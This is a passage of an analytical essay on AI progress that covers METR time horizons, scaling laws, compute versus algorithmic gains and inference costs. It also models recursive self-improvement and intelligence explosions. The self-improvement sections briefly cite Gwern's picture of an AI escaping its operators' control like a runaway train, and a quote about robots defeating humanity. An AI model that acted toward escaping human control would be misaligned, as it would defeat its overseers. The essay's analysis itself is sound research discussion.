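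Naam, however, bases his claim about growth on the 80% horizon, which he finds grew much more slowly than forecast. The same rough fit supports this, giving an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Both figures are guesses, because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. If they are right, agents have become much more likely to succeed at long research tasks while remaining almost as unreliable on short ones, and the horizon's growth rate depends on how often a user needs them to succeed.

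## How much of recent progress is bought with more computing

METR's graph plots task length against release date, so it leaves out how much computing each model took to build and run. A longer horizon can come from a better method or from more computing. Since 2020, AI companies have had a rough idea of how much a model improves with more computing, at least on one narrow measure.

### Neural scaling laws

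A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as the computing used for training, C, increased:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Formulas like this, which relate a model's error to its computing, data or size, are called neural scaling laws.

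With this exponent, ten times the computing cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing (2^20). Toby Ord centred his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox* on this figure and concluded that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies had already paid for one halving, that the next would take another million times the computing, and that they would probably never reach the one after that.

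If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the computing required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is better than exhaustive search, where effort grows exponentially with depth, but Ord says computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable, since the powers they meet in practice are seldom higher than 3.

The million-fold figure depends on what counts as error. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Suppose this minimum is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.7, so the reducible part is 1.0. If the reducible part is inversely proportional to the 0.15th power of computing, halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times the computing. The total loss then falls only to 2.2, and no amount of computing can halve it, because half of 2.7 is below the minimum. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible part would again take about a million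 times the computing.

Ord notes that in a later study, known as Chinchilla, the loss fell more slowly than a power law would predict, and he takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. But the loss would also slow in this way if it had a floor it could not go below, even if the part above the floor kept shrinking at its old rate.

The loss also doesn't translate simply into usefulness. When it falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 0.25% to 5%. That is a doubling on Ord's measure of accuracy but a twentyfold gain in probability, and neither number measures whether the model can fix a bug. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine, so it may change little even when a model gets much better at the few tokens that determine whether a calculation is right.

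GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 formula, each increase should have cut the loss by only about 19%, yet Ord himself describes both new models as very perceptible leaps. He also accepts that the financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures, which would make the spending sensible.

### Training computing and the Epoch Capabilities Index

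Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models grows about 5-fold a year, but it has no estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. For 2022–2024, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 90% range of 1.5- to 11.8-fold a year, which is wide because most of the estimates for the largest recent models are informal.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about 4-fold a year, and OpenAI's about 3-fold. These figures include computing used to serve customers, so they don't directly measure spending on training.

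Over the same years, the best ECI score rose by about 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. So the amount of computing used for training multiplies each year, while the index rises by a similar number of points each year, much as chess ratings did.

Better algorithms complicate the comparison because they reach the same performance with less computing. Researchers account for both with effective compute, which is the computing used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with twice the computing and an algorithm that needs half as much for the same performance, which makes its effective compute four times as large.

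Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold estimate is for the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Multiplying it by MacAskill and Moorhouse's further factor of 3 for improvements after the main training gives a total of 9. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the yearly fall in the cost of training at "maybe ~4x", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, but a cost in dollars can also fall because chips get cheaper.

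"The same performance" is hard to define when two models differ greatly in ability. METR notes that researchers have often measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which misses the gains from training it to reason. METR also notes that no single benchmark can fairly compare a very weak model with a very strong one.

The choice of estimate changes how much capability each unit of effort seems to buy. The table is illustrative arithmetic, which assumes that training computing grows 5-fold and the ECI rises by 15 points every year:

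| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points per tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 21 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 13 |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 10 |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 6 |

All four rows describe the same record. If S is the number of points per tenfold increase and A is the yearly gain from algorithms, then

15 = S × (log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ A)

This equation has two unknowns, so researchers have to measure S separately, by training models with the same method and different amounts of computing. The higher S is, the larger the share of progress that came from more computing rather than better methods.

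The acceleration in 2024 rules out some combinations. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. If S had been 13 all along, a 5-fold rise in training computing would by itself have added 9 points a year, so algorithms would have had to get worse. If S was 10, the yearly gain from algorithms was about 1.3-fold before the change and 6-fold after it. Either algorithms started to improve much faster, or something missing from the equation, such as the computing a model uses to answer, began to matter more. Lewis's doubts about the new benchmarks also apply here.

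OpenAI's releases in 2025 suggest that the amount of computing used in training matters less than the long-run trend implies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, trained on a much larger scale, disappointed many people. GPT-5 then used less computing than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Until then, each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much computing as the one before.

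Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold step would have tied up at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 graphics processors that OpenAI had, by one estimate, at the start of that year. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the fast progress of 2024–2025 came essentially "for free", because the companies' computing costs grew no faster than before.

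METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides similar evidence from inside one company, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause this, and thought that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance.

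The size of the speed-up is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because the finding is about the change in pace, the computing used for training could still account for much of the progress Anthropic was already making. A single release can also depend on an unusually large training run, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) raises that possibility for Claude Mythos.

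### Computing used to answer a question

A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference, the computing a model uses to answer, every time someone asks a question. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train. Training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the model answers a billion questions, and one cent if it answers ten billion. If inference costs a dollar per answer, it adds a dollar in both cases.

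Reasoning models use far more inference than earlier ones because they produce so many intermediate steps. Companies often advertise the benefit with a chart of accuracy against computing, in which each equal distance along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing by ten. An invented model shows what such an axis can hide:

| Cost per question | Accuracy | Cost of each extra percentage point since the row above |
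|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | |
| $10 | 40% | $0.45 |
| $100 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $45 |

On a logarithmic axis, the four points form a straight line, which seems to show steady returns. On an ordinary axis, the first three would fall in the left-hand tenth of the chart, and the line from there to the fourth would be long and nearly flat. Both charts are accurate, but a reader can't work out how much more computing a higher score requires if the company leaves the numbers off the axis, as OpenAI did when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. In his summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which lists his essays, Ord warns that charts of this type "can be highly misleading".

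Spending more on computing may be worthwhile even when the return per dollar is poor. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, agrees that logarithmic returns probably limit everyday use, but suggests there could be thresholds. For example, somebody might gladly pay $100,000 for a query that solved an open research problem if a $100 query couldn't. The writer doesn't know whether such thresholds are common. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected the gains from inference to be unpredictable and to vary greatly between fields.

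Ord (2025) goes further in *How well does RL scale?*, which discusses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. He argues that RL mostly helps a model make productive use of a longer chain of thought. RL also somewhat improves answers of a fixed length, but in his view not enough to drive AI progress. If he is right, a company that trains its model with more RL also has to pay more for every answer to get most of the benefit.

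Ord's main numbers come from two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundred times more computing for inference raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord estimated that RL would need about 10,000 times the computing to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. The rounded percentages give about 4,000, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the slopes. He found that comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 were broadly consistent with his estimate.

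Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument, including that RL enables models to do harder tasks largely by letting them use longer outputs. But it objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on unlabelled axes, and that o1 was an early attempt, made when RL was such a small part of the training cost that OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently. In a separate, much smaller-scale study, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much accuracy as an older one for each tenfold increase in computing.

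That result also bears on Ord's more general claim in *The Scaling Paradox* that algorithmic progress leaves the scaling behaviour of AI as bad as before and only divides the computing required by about 3 each year. For the chess programs, the equivalent would be a faster machine with the same branching factor. A method with a steeper slope does more, because its advantage grows with the amount of computing. The evidence for such a method is limited to small experiments, though, and even dividing the computing required by 3 every year is worth as much as tripling the computing available every year.

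### Longer tasks and higher bills

Ord has also examined how the cost of running AI agents on METR's tasks changed as the agents' horizons lengthened. If reaching a longer horizon with each new model requires spending much more, then some of the trend on METR's graph reflects increased spending.

The cost of running a model can't by itself show how much progress comes from more computing, because it can rise for two reasons. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates them. A model may use more compute on the same task to improve its chances, or it may complete a larger task, which naturally takes more work. Suppose one agent does a job that takes a person one hour for $2, and its successor does a two-hour job for $4. The cost has doubled, but so has the wage the employer saves. If the successor instead needed $4 for the one-hour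 job, its success would have come from using more compute on the same task.

Redwood Research concludes that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable growth in inference. Its finding that agents' costs haven't risen relative to wages as tasks got longer supports this. The timing of the progress is less conclusive. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models, but heavier RL and growing inference arrived within the same few months, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

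Epoch AI's main objection to Ord's cost comparison is that every model in it was among the best available when it came out. Such a comparison shows what it costs to reach a level of performance first, but not how much cheaper that performance becomes a year later.

### The price of a fixed result

On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million, a 9-fold reduction. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only 3-fold, which is equivalent to about 5-fold over a full year.

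Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given AI capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first AI able to do some job costs $50,000, the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it would be $2,000 after two years.

Models become cheaper to run as chips cost less, engineers find ways to produce each token with less computing, and models learn to reason more briefly. Developers also use distillation, in which a large model produces examples of good reasoning and a smaller, cheaper one learns to imitate them. The price of the small model leaves out the work of training the large one.

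*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold. Both can happen at once because the frontier is always the newest models, and developers have used much of what they saved on old tasks to attempt harder ones.

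Prices are an imperfect measure of computing because they include the seller's profit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found much smaller falls among models with open licences. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the computing. The difference suggests that part of the overall fall came from sellers cutting their profit margins.

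Epoch AI has become more cautious about its price-per-token figures, because they leave out reasoning models and because developers may have trained their models on the benchmarks. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the cost of useful work may be falling more slowly than 5- to 10-fold a year. Models below a certain size probably can't do general work, however well developers train them.

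Even a much slower fall in price would be hard to explain if companies were improving results only by using more computing. A company that ran an unchanged method on more chips would pay as much for last year's result as it did last year, apart from savings on cheaper hardware. This was true of the invented puzzle solver but is not true of current language models.

### If spending stopped growing

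Suppose the budget for the largest training run stayed the same from now on, while cheaper chips still gave 1.4 times as much computing for the money each year, roughly the pace of Moore's law. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 15-fold. At 13 ECI points per tenfold increase, the index would rise by about 8 points a year instead of 15. With the 60-fold estimate for algorithmic progress and 6 points per tenfold increase, it would rise by about 12.

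Both figures assume that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before, but the link that Whitfill and colleagues draw between computing and better algorithms implies that they would improve more slowly. If all progress slowed in proportion to the growth of computing, the index would rise by only about 3 points a year. Progress sped up in 2024–2025 while computing grew at its old pace, which is evidence against such a tight link. But computing was still growing about 5-fold a year, so nobody has yet seen what happens to progress when that growth stops.

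People who use AI might notice a slowdown later than its developers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. Those users wouldn't necessarily lose anything, because efficiency is improving fast enough that cheap models should soon match today's best ones.

Fichte and colleagues tested SAT solvers by running old and new programs on old and new machines, and a similar test of AI models would do much to settle the argument. A company could train one model with its 2023 method and one with its 2026 method on a 2023 computing budget, then do the same on a 2026 budget. Comparing the two budgets within a method gives S, the number of ECI points gained from ten times the computing, and comparing the two methods on the same budget gives the gain from algorithms. As with SAT, the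 two gains may not simply add together, because some new methods work well only on a large scale. The test would be expensive, since two of the four models would need a frontier computing budget.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest that offers a cheap way to measure progress that doesn't come from more computing. Competitors race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware, so a new record can come only from a better method. METR has studied the records to see how much AI agents contributed to them. However, a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

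For finished models, outsiders can run the comparison by testing each model at several fixed prices per question. The Erdős test used a single limit of $300. The invented model scored 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. If its successor reaches 80% at $100, the same result has become ten times cheaper, but if it still needs $1,000, the developer has found no cheaper way to reach that score. Even if the successor scores higher at every price, outsiders can't tell whether the developer found a better method or paid for a larger training run, because only the developer knows how much computing that run used.

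## Whether costly search prevents runaway self-improvement

Until recently, people did nearly all the research that improved AI. If AI systems take over that research, each gain in capability could speed up the next, which is how Good expected an intelligence explosion to start. But if better AI designs are exponentially hard to find, a more capable designer may get only slightly further than the one before it, and the feedback could fade out.

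### The argument from computational complexity

In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. One of his six arguments was that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". His examples were undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs, and algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially.

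Exponentially growing computing makes steady progress on a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially, but its progress slows when the difficulty grows faster than exponentially. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so each thousandfold increase in computing adds about 10 choices. Trying every order of n items takes n! steps, which grows faster. With 10^12 steps, a computer can handle 14 items, and a thousand times as many steps raises that to 17. Going from 10^30 steps to 10^33 raises it only from 28 to 30.

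Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, while AI relies on heuristics that often work in practice. But he thought a superhuman intelligence would still be unable to solve some classes of problems, even approximately.

In 2014, Naam applied the argument to the design of minds. Gwern quotes him as saying that if designing intelligence is an "N² problem", an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam appears to assume that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that an AI of intelligence 2 can do 2 units. That AI could then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

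In a follow-up post, Naam used a reader's spreadsheet in which an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind is proportional to its intelligence, successive generations have intelligence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the difficulty is proportional to the square of its intelligence, they have intelligence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, and he thought it quite likely that the real difficulty was exponential.

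The limit of 4 comes from assuming that every generation has the same amount of computation and starts from nothing. Gwern objects that an AI could produce an equally intelligent successor just by copying its own program, and could obtain more computing power. Suppose instead that each AI builds on earlier work. Reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and an AI at that level does I units a year. Going from 10 to 11 then takes 21 units, or about two years. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two years. Under these assumptions, intelligence grows linearly and without limit, but doesn't run away.

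Exponential difficulty slows self-improvement much more. If reaching intelligence I takes e^I units, going from 3 to 4 takes about 10 years and going from 10 to 11 takes about 3,600. Naam's conclusion therefore holds if designing AI is exponentially hard, but he would have to show that it is.

### What the replies establish

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of Walsh's arguments. He agreed that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but pointed out that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

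Yampolskiy also responded to Walsh's argument about diminishing returns. Walsh had noted that if each generation improves by half as much as the last one did, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Yampolskiy countered with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose total grows without limit. He is right about the mathematics, but this total grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. Diminishing returns therefore don't guarantee a limit on intelligence, but they can still make its growth very slow.

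According to Gwern, the complexity argument assumes that most useful problems are exponentially hard, that even the best system can therefore solve only slightly larger ones, and that doing so brings only slightly greater rewards. He disputes all three assumptions. SAT solvers and AlphaFold 2 support his objections that worst-case difficulty need not be typical and that approximate answers can be good enough. He adds that people face the same limits as machines, and quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems quickly, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

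Small advantages can also add up to a decisive one. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at 2,882. That gap implies an expected score of about 94% per game for Komodo. Gwern calculates that if this were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

These are good replies to the claim that complexity will keep AI from having large effects. They do less to show that self-improvement would accelerate, and Gwern doesn't think it has to accelerate forever. He thinks it matters only whether the improvements end above human level, just as a runaway train only has to escape its operators' control.

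Nobody has shown that designing AI is an exponentially hard problem. A designer also needs only an AI better than the last one, not the best possible one, and worst-case theorems give little guidance about how hard that is.

Walsh put more weight on another objection, that being able to do a task is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but people still did the work of improving deep learning. Yampolskiy considered this probably the strongest of the six objections. The objection is weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Even so, AI can contribute to research without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

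### Equations for self-improvement

Whether progress accelerates depends on how the rate of improvement changes as AI gets better. In his Princeton CITP post, Felten assumed that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log I

Here k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in intelligence adds the same amount to the speed of progress, just as each tenfold increase in computing added the same number of Elo points in chess. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to T × log T. Going from T = 1,000 to T = 2,000 therefore multiplies intelligence by 2.2, whereas linear growth would multiply it by 2.

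Economists usually use a power instead of a logarithm. With A for capability,

dA/dt = k × A^x

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−x) times as long as the one before, so the exponent x determines the kind of growth.

| Exponent x | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | With the square of time |
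| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | Infinite after about 15 times the first doubling |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite after twice the first doubling |

If the exponent x is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If it is above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity, so a small difference in x near 1 can change the outcome completely. In the version of Naam's model where each AI builds on earlier work, x is 0 when difficulty rises with the square of intelligence and 1 when difficulty is proportional to intelligence.

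The chess record doesn't show which exponent is right for AI research. Suppose intelligence plays the part in research that computing plays in chess. Chess ratings rise with the logarithm of computing, so if a machine's contribution to research grew like ratings, Felten's equation would hold and intelligence would grow like T × log T. Winning odds rise with about the 0.6 power of computing. If the contribution grew like the odds, x would be 0.6 and intelligence would grow like T^2.5, which is much faster but still slower than exponential. If it grew like the square of the odds, x would be 1.2 and the model would have a singularity. The right exponent depends on how much the machine's work adds to A each year, which can't be settled by choosing a scale for skill.

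### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considered what happens when the rate of improvement is some other function of capability, f(A). At that rate, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

As long as f(A) stays positive, A becomes infinite only if the total is finite, in which case it does so at t*.

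Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at the rate f(A) = A². It reaches level A at time 1 − 1/A, which is 0.9 for level 10 and 0.99 for level 100, so it passes every level before time 1. If f(A) = A instead, it reaches level A at time ln A, which is 2.3 for level 10 and 4.6 for level 100. This time grows without limit as the level rises, so there is no date by which A has passed every level.

The function f(A) = A × log A falls between these two cases. A's growth rate rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral is log(log A), which also increases without limit, so A stays finite at every date and there is no singularity. Starting from 2, and with natural logarithms, A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity.

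The equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from each other's work. Ord regards this as a narrow possibility, since duplicated effort or harder problems could easily slow growth to an exponential rate or below. Slightly stronger feedback, such as A × (log A)^1.1, would produce a singularity.

Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that a singularity is approaching. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. If this pattern continued, A would grow roughly like e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year but never become infinite. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a singularity is approaching either, because the integral depends on how f behaves at levels that no system has reached.

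### The time each cycle takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't benefit from a better design until someone has built it. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of self-improvement takes, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose each cycle takes one year and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If it instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per year, it would become infinite after one year. With yearly cycles, capability is finite at every date, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that capability grow without limit from cycle to cycle and that the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time.

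If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the total time is the sum Yampolskiy used, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, all the cycles together take about 101 years, so a gain of only 1/n in the nth cycle is enough for a singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if everything else stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over research, continue as a faster exponential once the cycles can't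 get any shorter, and eventually level off.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, obtained a related result for a model in which improvements help with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative feedback strength, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, A would grow from 1,000 to a million in the first 6.4 months, then to a trillion in the next, then to 10^24.

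Progress can be too fast for people to manage even if it isn't heading for infinity. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

If A = e^I, steady growth in I is exponential growth in A, as with the two rating scales for chess. A singularity is different. Suppose that A is 1 divided by the number of years left until t*:

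| Years left | A | log₁₀ A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3 |

Log A rises much more slowly than A, but if A goes to infinity at a finite date (a finite-time singularity), log A goes to infinity at the same date.

Runaway growth disappears when capability is measured on a bounded scale. For example, an infinite time horizon can mean only a success rate of 100%. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency. Even unlimited effective compute might leave an AI system weak at tasks whose results nobody can reliably score, because current training depends on such scores.

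Runaway growth depends on the strength of the feedback, which determines whether each doubling of A, or each equal step in I, takes less time than the one before. Resolving the dispute about whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore wouldn't settle whether it will run away.

### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better?

Thorstad argues that feedback will be too weak to cause runaway self-improvement because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are warier and deeper. In drug research, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved over 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

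Thorstad's example from computing comes from the economists Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problem gets harder no matter who works on it. Even a slow decline would compound over many cycles of self-improvement.

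The figures for chips support a less pessimistic reading. An eighteenfold drop in productivity means that keeping the same pace took 18 times as much research, or just over four doublings. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of research effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of the transistor count. If twice as many transistors could do twice as much research, research effort would grow much faster than the difficulty of making further progress. However, chips didn't do the research, and making them also required factories and capital, so this isn't evidence that a real feedback loop would run away. But it does show that the feedback need not be weak even when ideas become much harder to find.

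Eth and Davidson (2025), in the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this balance with r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. They count software as twice as good if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would. If doubling the AI workforce doubles the speed of research, r is related to the exponent x in the growth equation by x = 2 − 1/r. The values of x and r generally differ, but the threshold for both is 1.

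Suppose that AI takes over all AI research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of software takes a month:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

If r is 3, software would double infinitely many times within about 81 days. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to reduce r before then, but they don't know how far software could improve first. If r is 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. A runaway and a slowdown could therefore look similar for the first month or two.

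To estimate r, they used earlier work by Epoch AI that compared gains in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For instance, if efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every 13 months, r is about 1.4.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
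| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The chess estimate supports Felten's suspicion that returns in chess are too weak for runaway self-improvement. But the highest estimate is for SAT, which also has an exponential search space, so such a space doesn't by itself mean that research on better methods has poor returns.

None of these figures directly measures r for today's AI models. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field, and its range of 0.8 to 2.4 spans the threshold. Epoch AI measured research effort in vision by counting the people publishing papers, which doesn't account for changes in their productivity. The figures also leave out gains in capability that efficiency doesn't capture. Eth and Davidson think these gains could double r, and that methods which add to the gains from better training could double it again.

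The estimates may also be too high. The computing available for experiments grew during the same years, so some of the progress may have come from running more experiments. AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips wouldn't have that help. Eth and Davidson treat this limit on chips as one of two main obstacles, along with the months needed to train each new model. They think more efficient experiments and training could overcome both. Thorstad is more doubtful, because any step that can't be sped up limits the whole process, as in Barak's formula for output per worker.

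Li and colleagues use more recent estimates from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. That paper's central values give r = 1.39, and one of its estimates has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a simple probability curve to that range and got a 74% chance that r is above 1.

The central value of r depends heavily on how strongly research output is assumed to respond to more labour. In this model r is λ/β, where λ measures that response and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The working paper has λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so doubling research labour produces about 2.6 times the output. In the economic model that Ord starts from, λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 1 and the same β, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold.

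Even if r is above 1, a runaway could take a long time. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, capability initially doubled about every 4.5 months. Half of the cases with r above 1 reached the singularity within about 17 months, but 7% took more than ten years. The long waits occurred when r was just above 1, because each doubling then took only slightly less time than the last.

### Signs of feedback inside AI companies

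AI systems do a growing share of the work in AI research. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurement that, in mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They caution that running time doesn't measure useful research labour or r. OpenAI also noted that its computing had grown and that people still had to direct the work.

METR's conclusion that AI assistance caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is better evidence of feedback. But a single increase in pace doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, because adding AI labour to a human research team can speed up the work at any value of r. In runaway self-improvement, the pace would keep rising as the models improved, even if the company added no staff or chips.

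Companies could also weaken the feedback deliberately. In the model that Li and colleagues use, a company only postpones the singularity if it moves a constant share of its AI workforce to other work, such as safety. To prevent the singularity, it has to move a growing share. When r is 1.39, keeping growth to an ordinary exponential means moving 47% of the workforce by the time capability has risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold.

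### How early an acceleration could be detected

Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish a runaway from steady exponential growth. In their model, new ideas arrive at random, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait between ideas stays the same under steady growth, while in a runaway each idea shortens it. The observer sees every idea, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a set number of ideas, the observer must decide which process is under way, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

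The table uses r = 1.39 and the same starting pace of one doubling about every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

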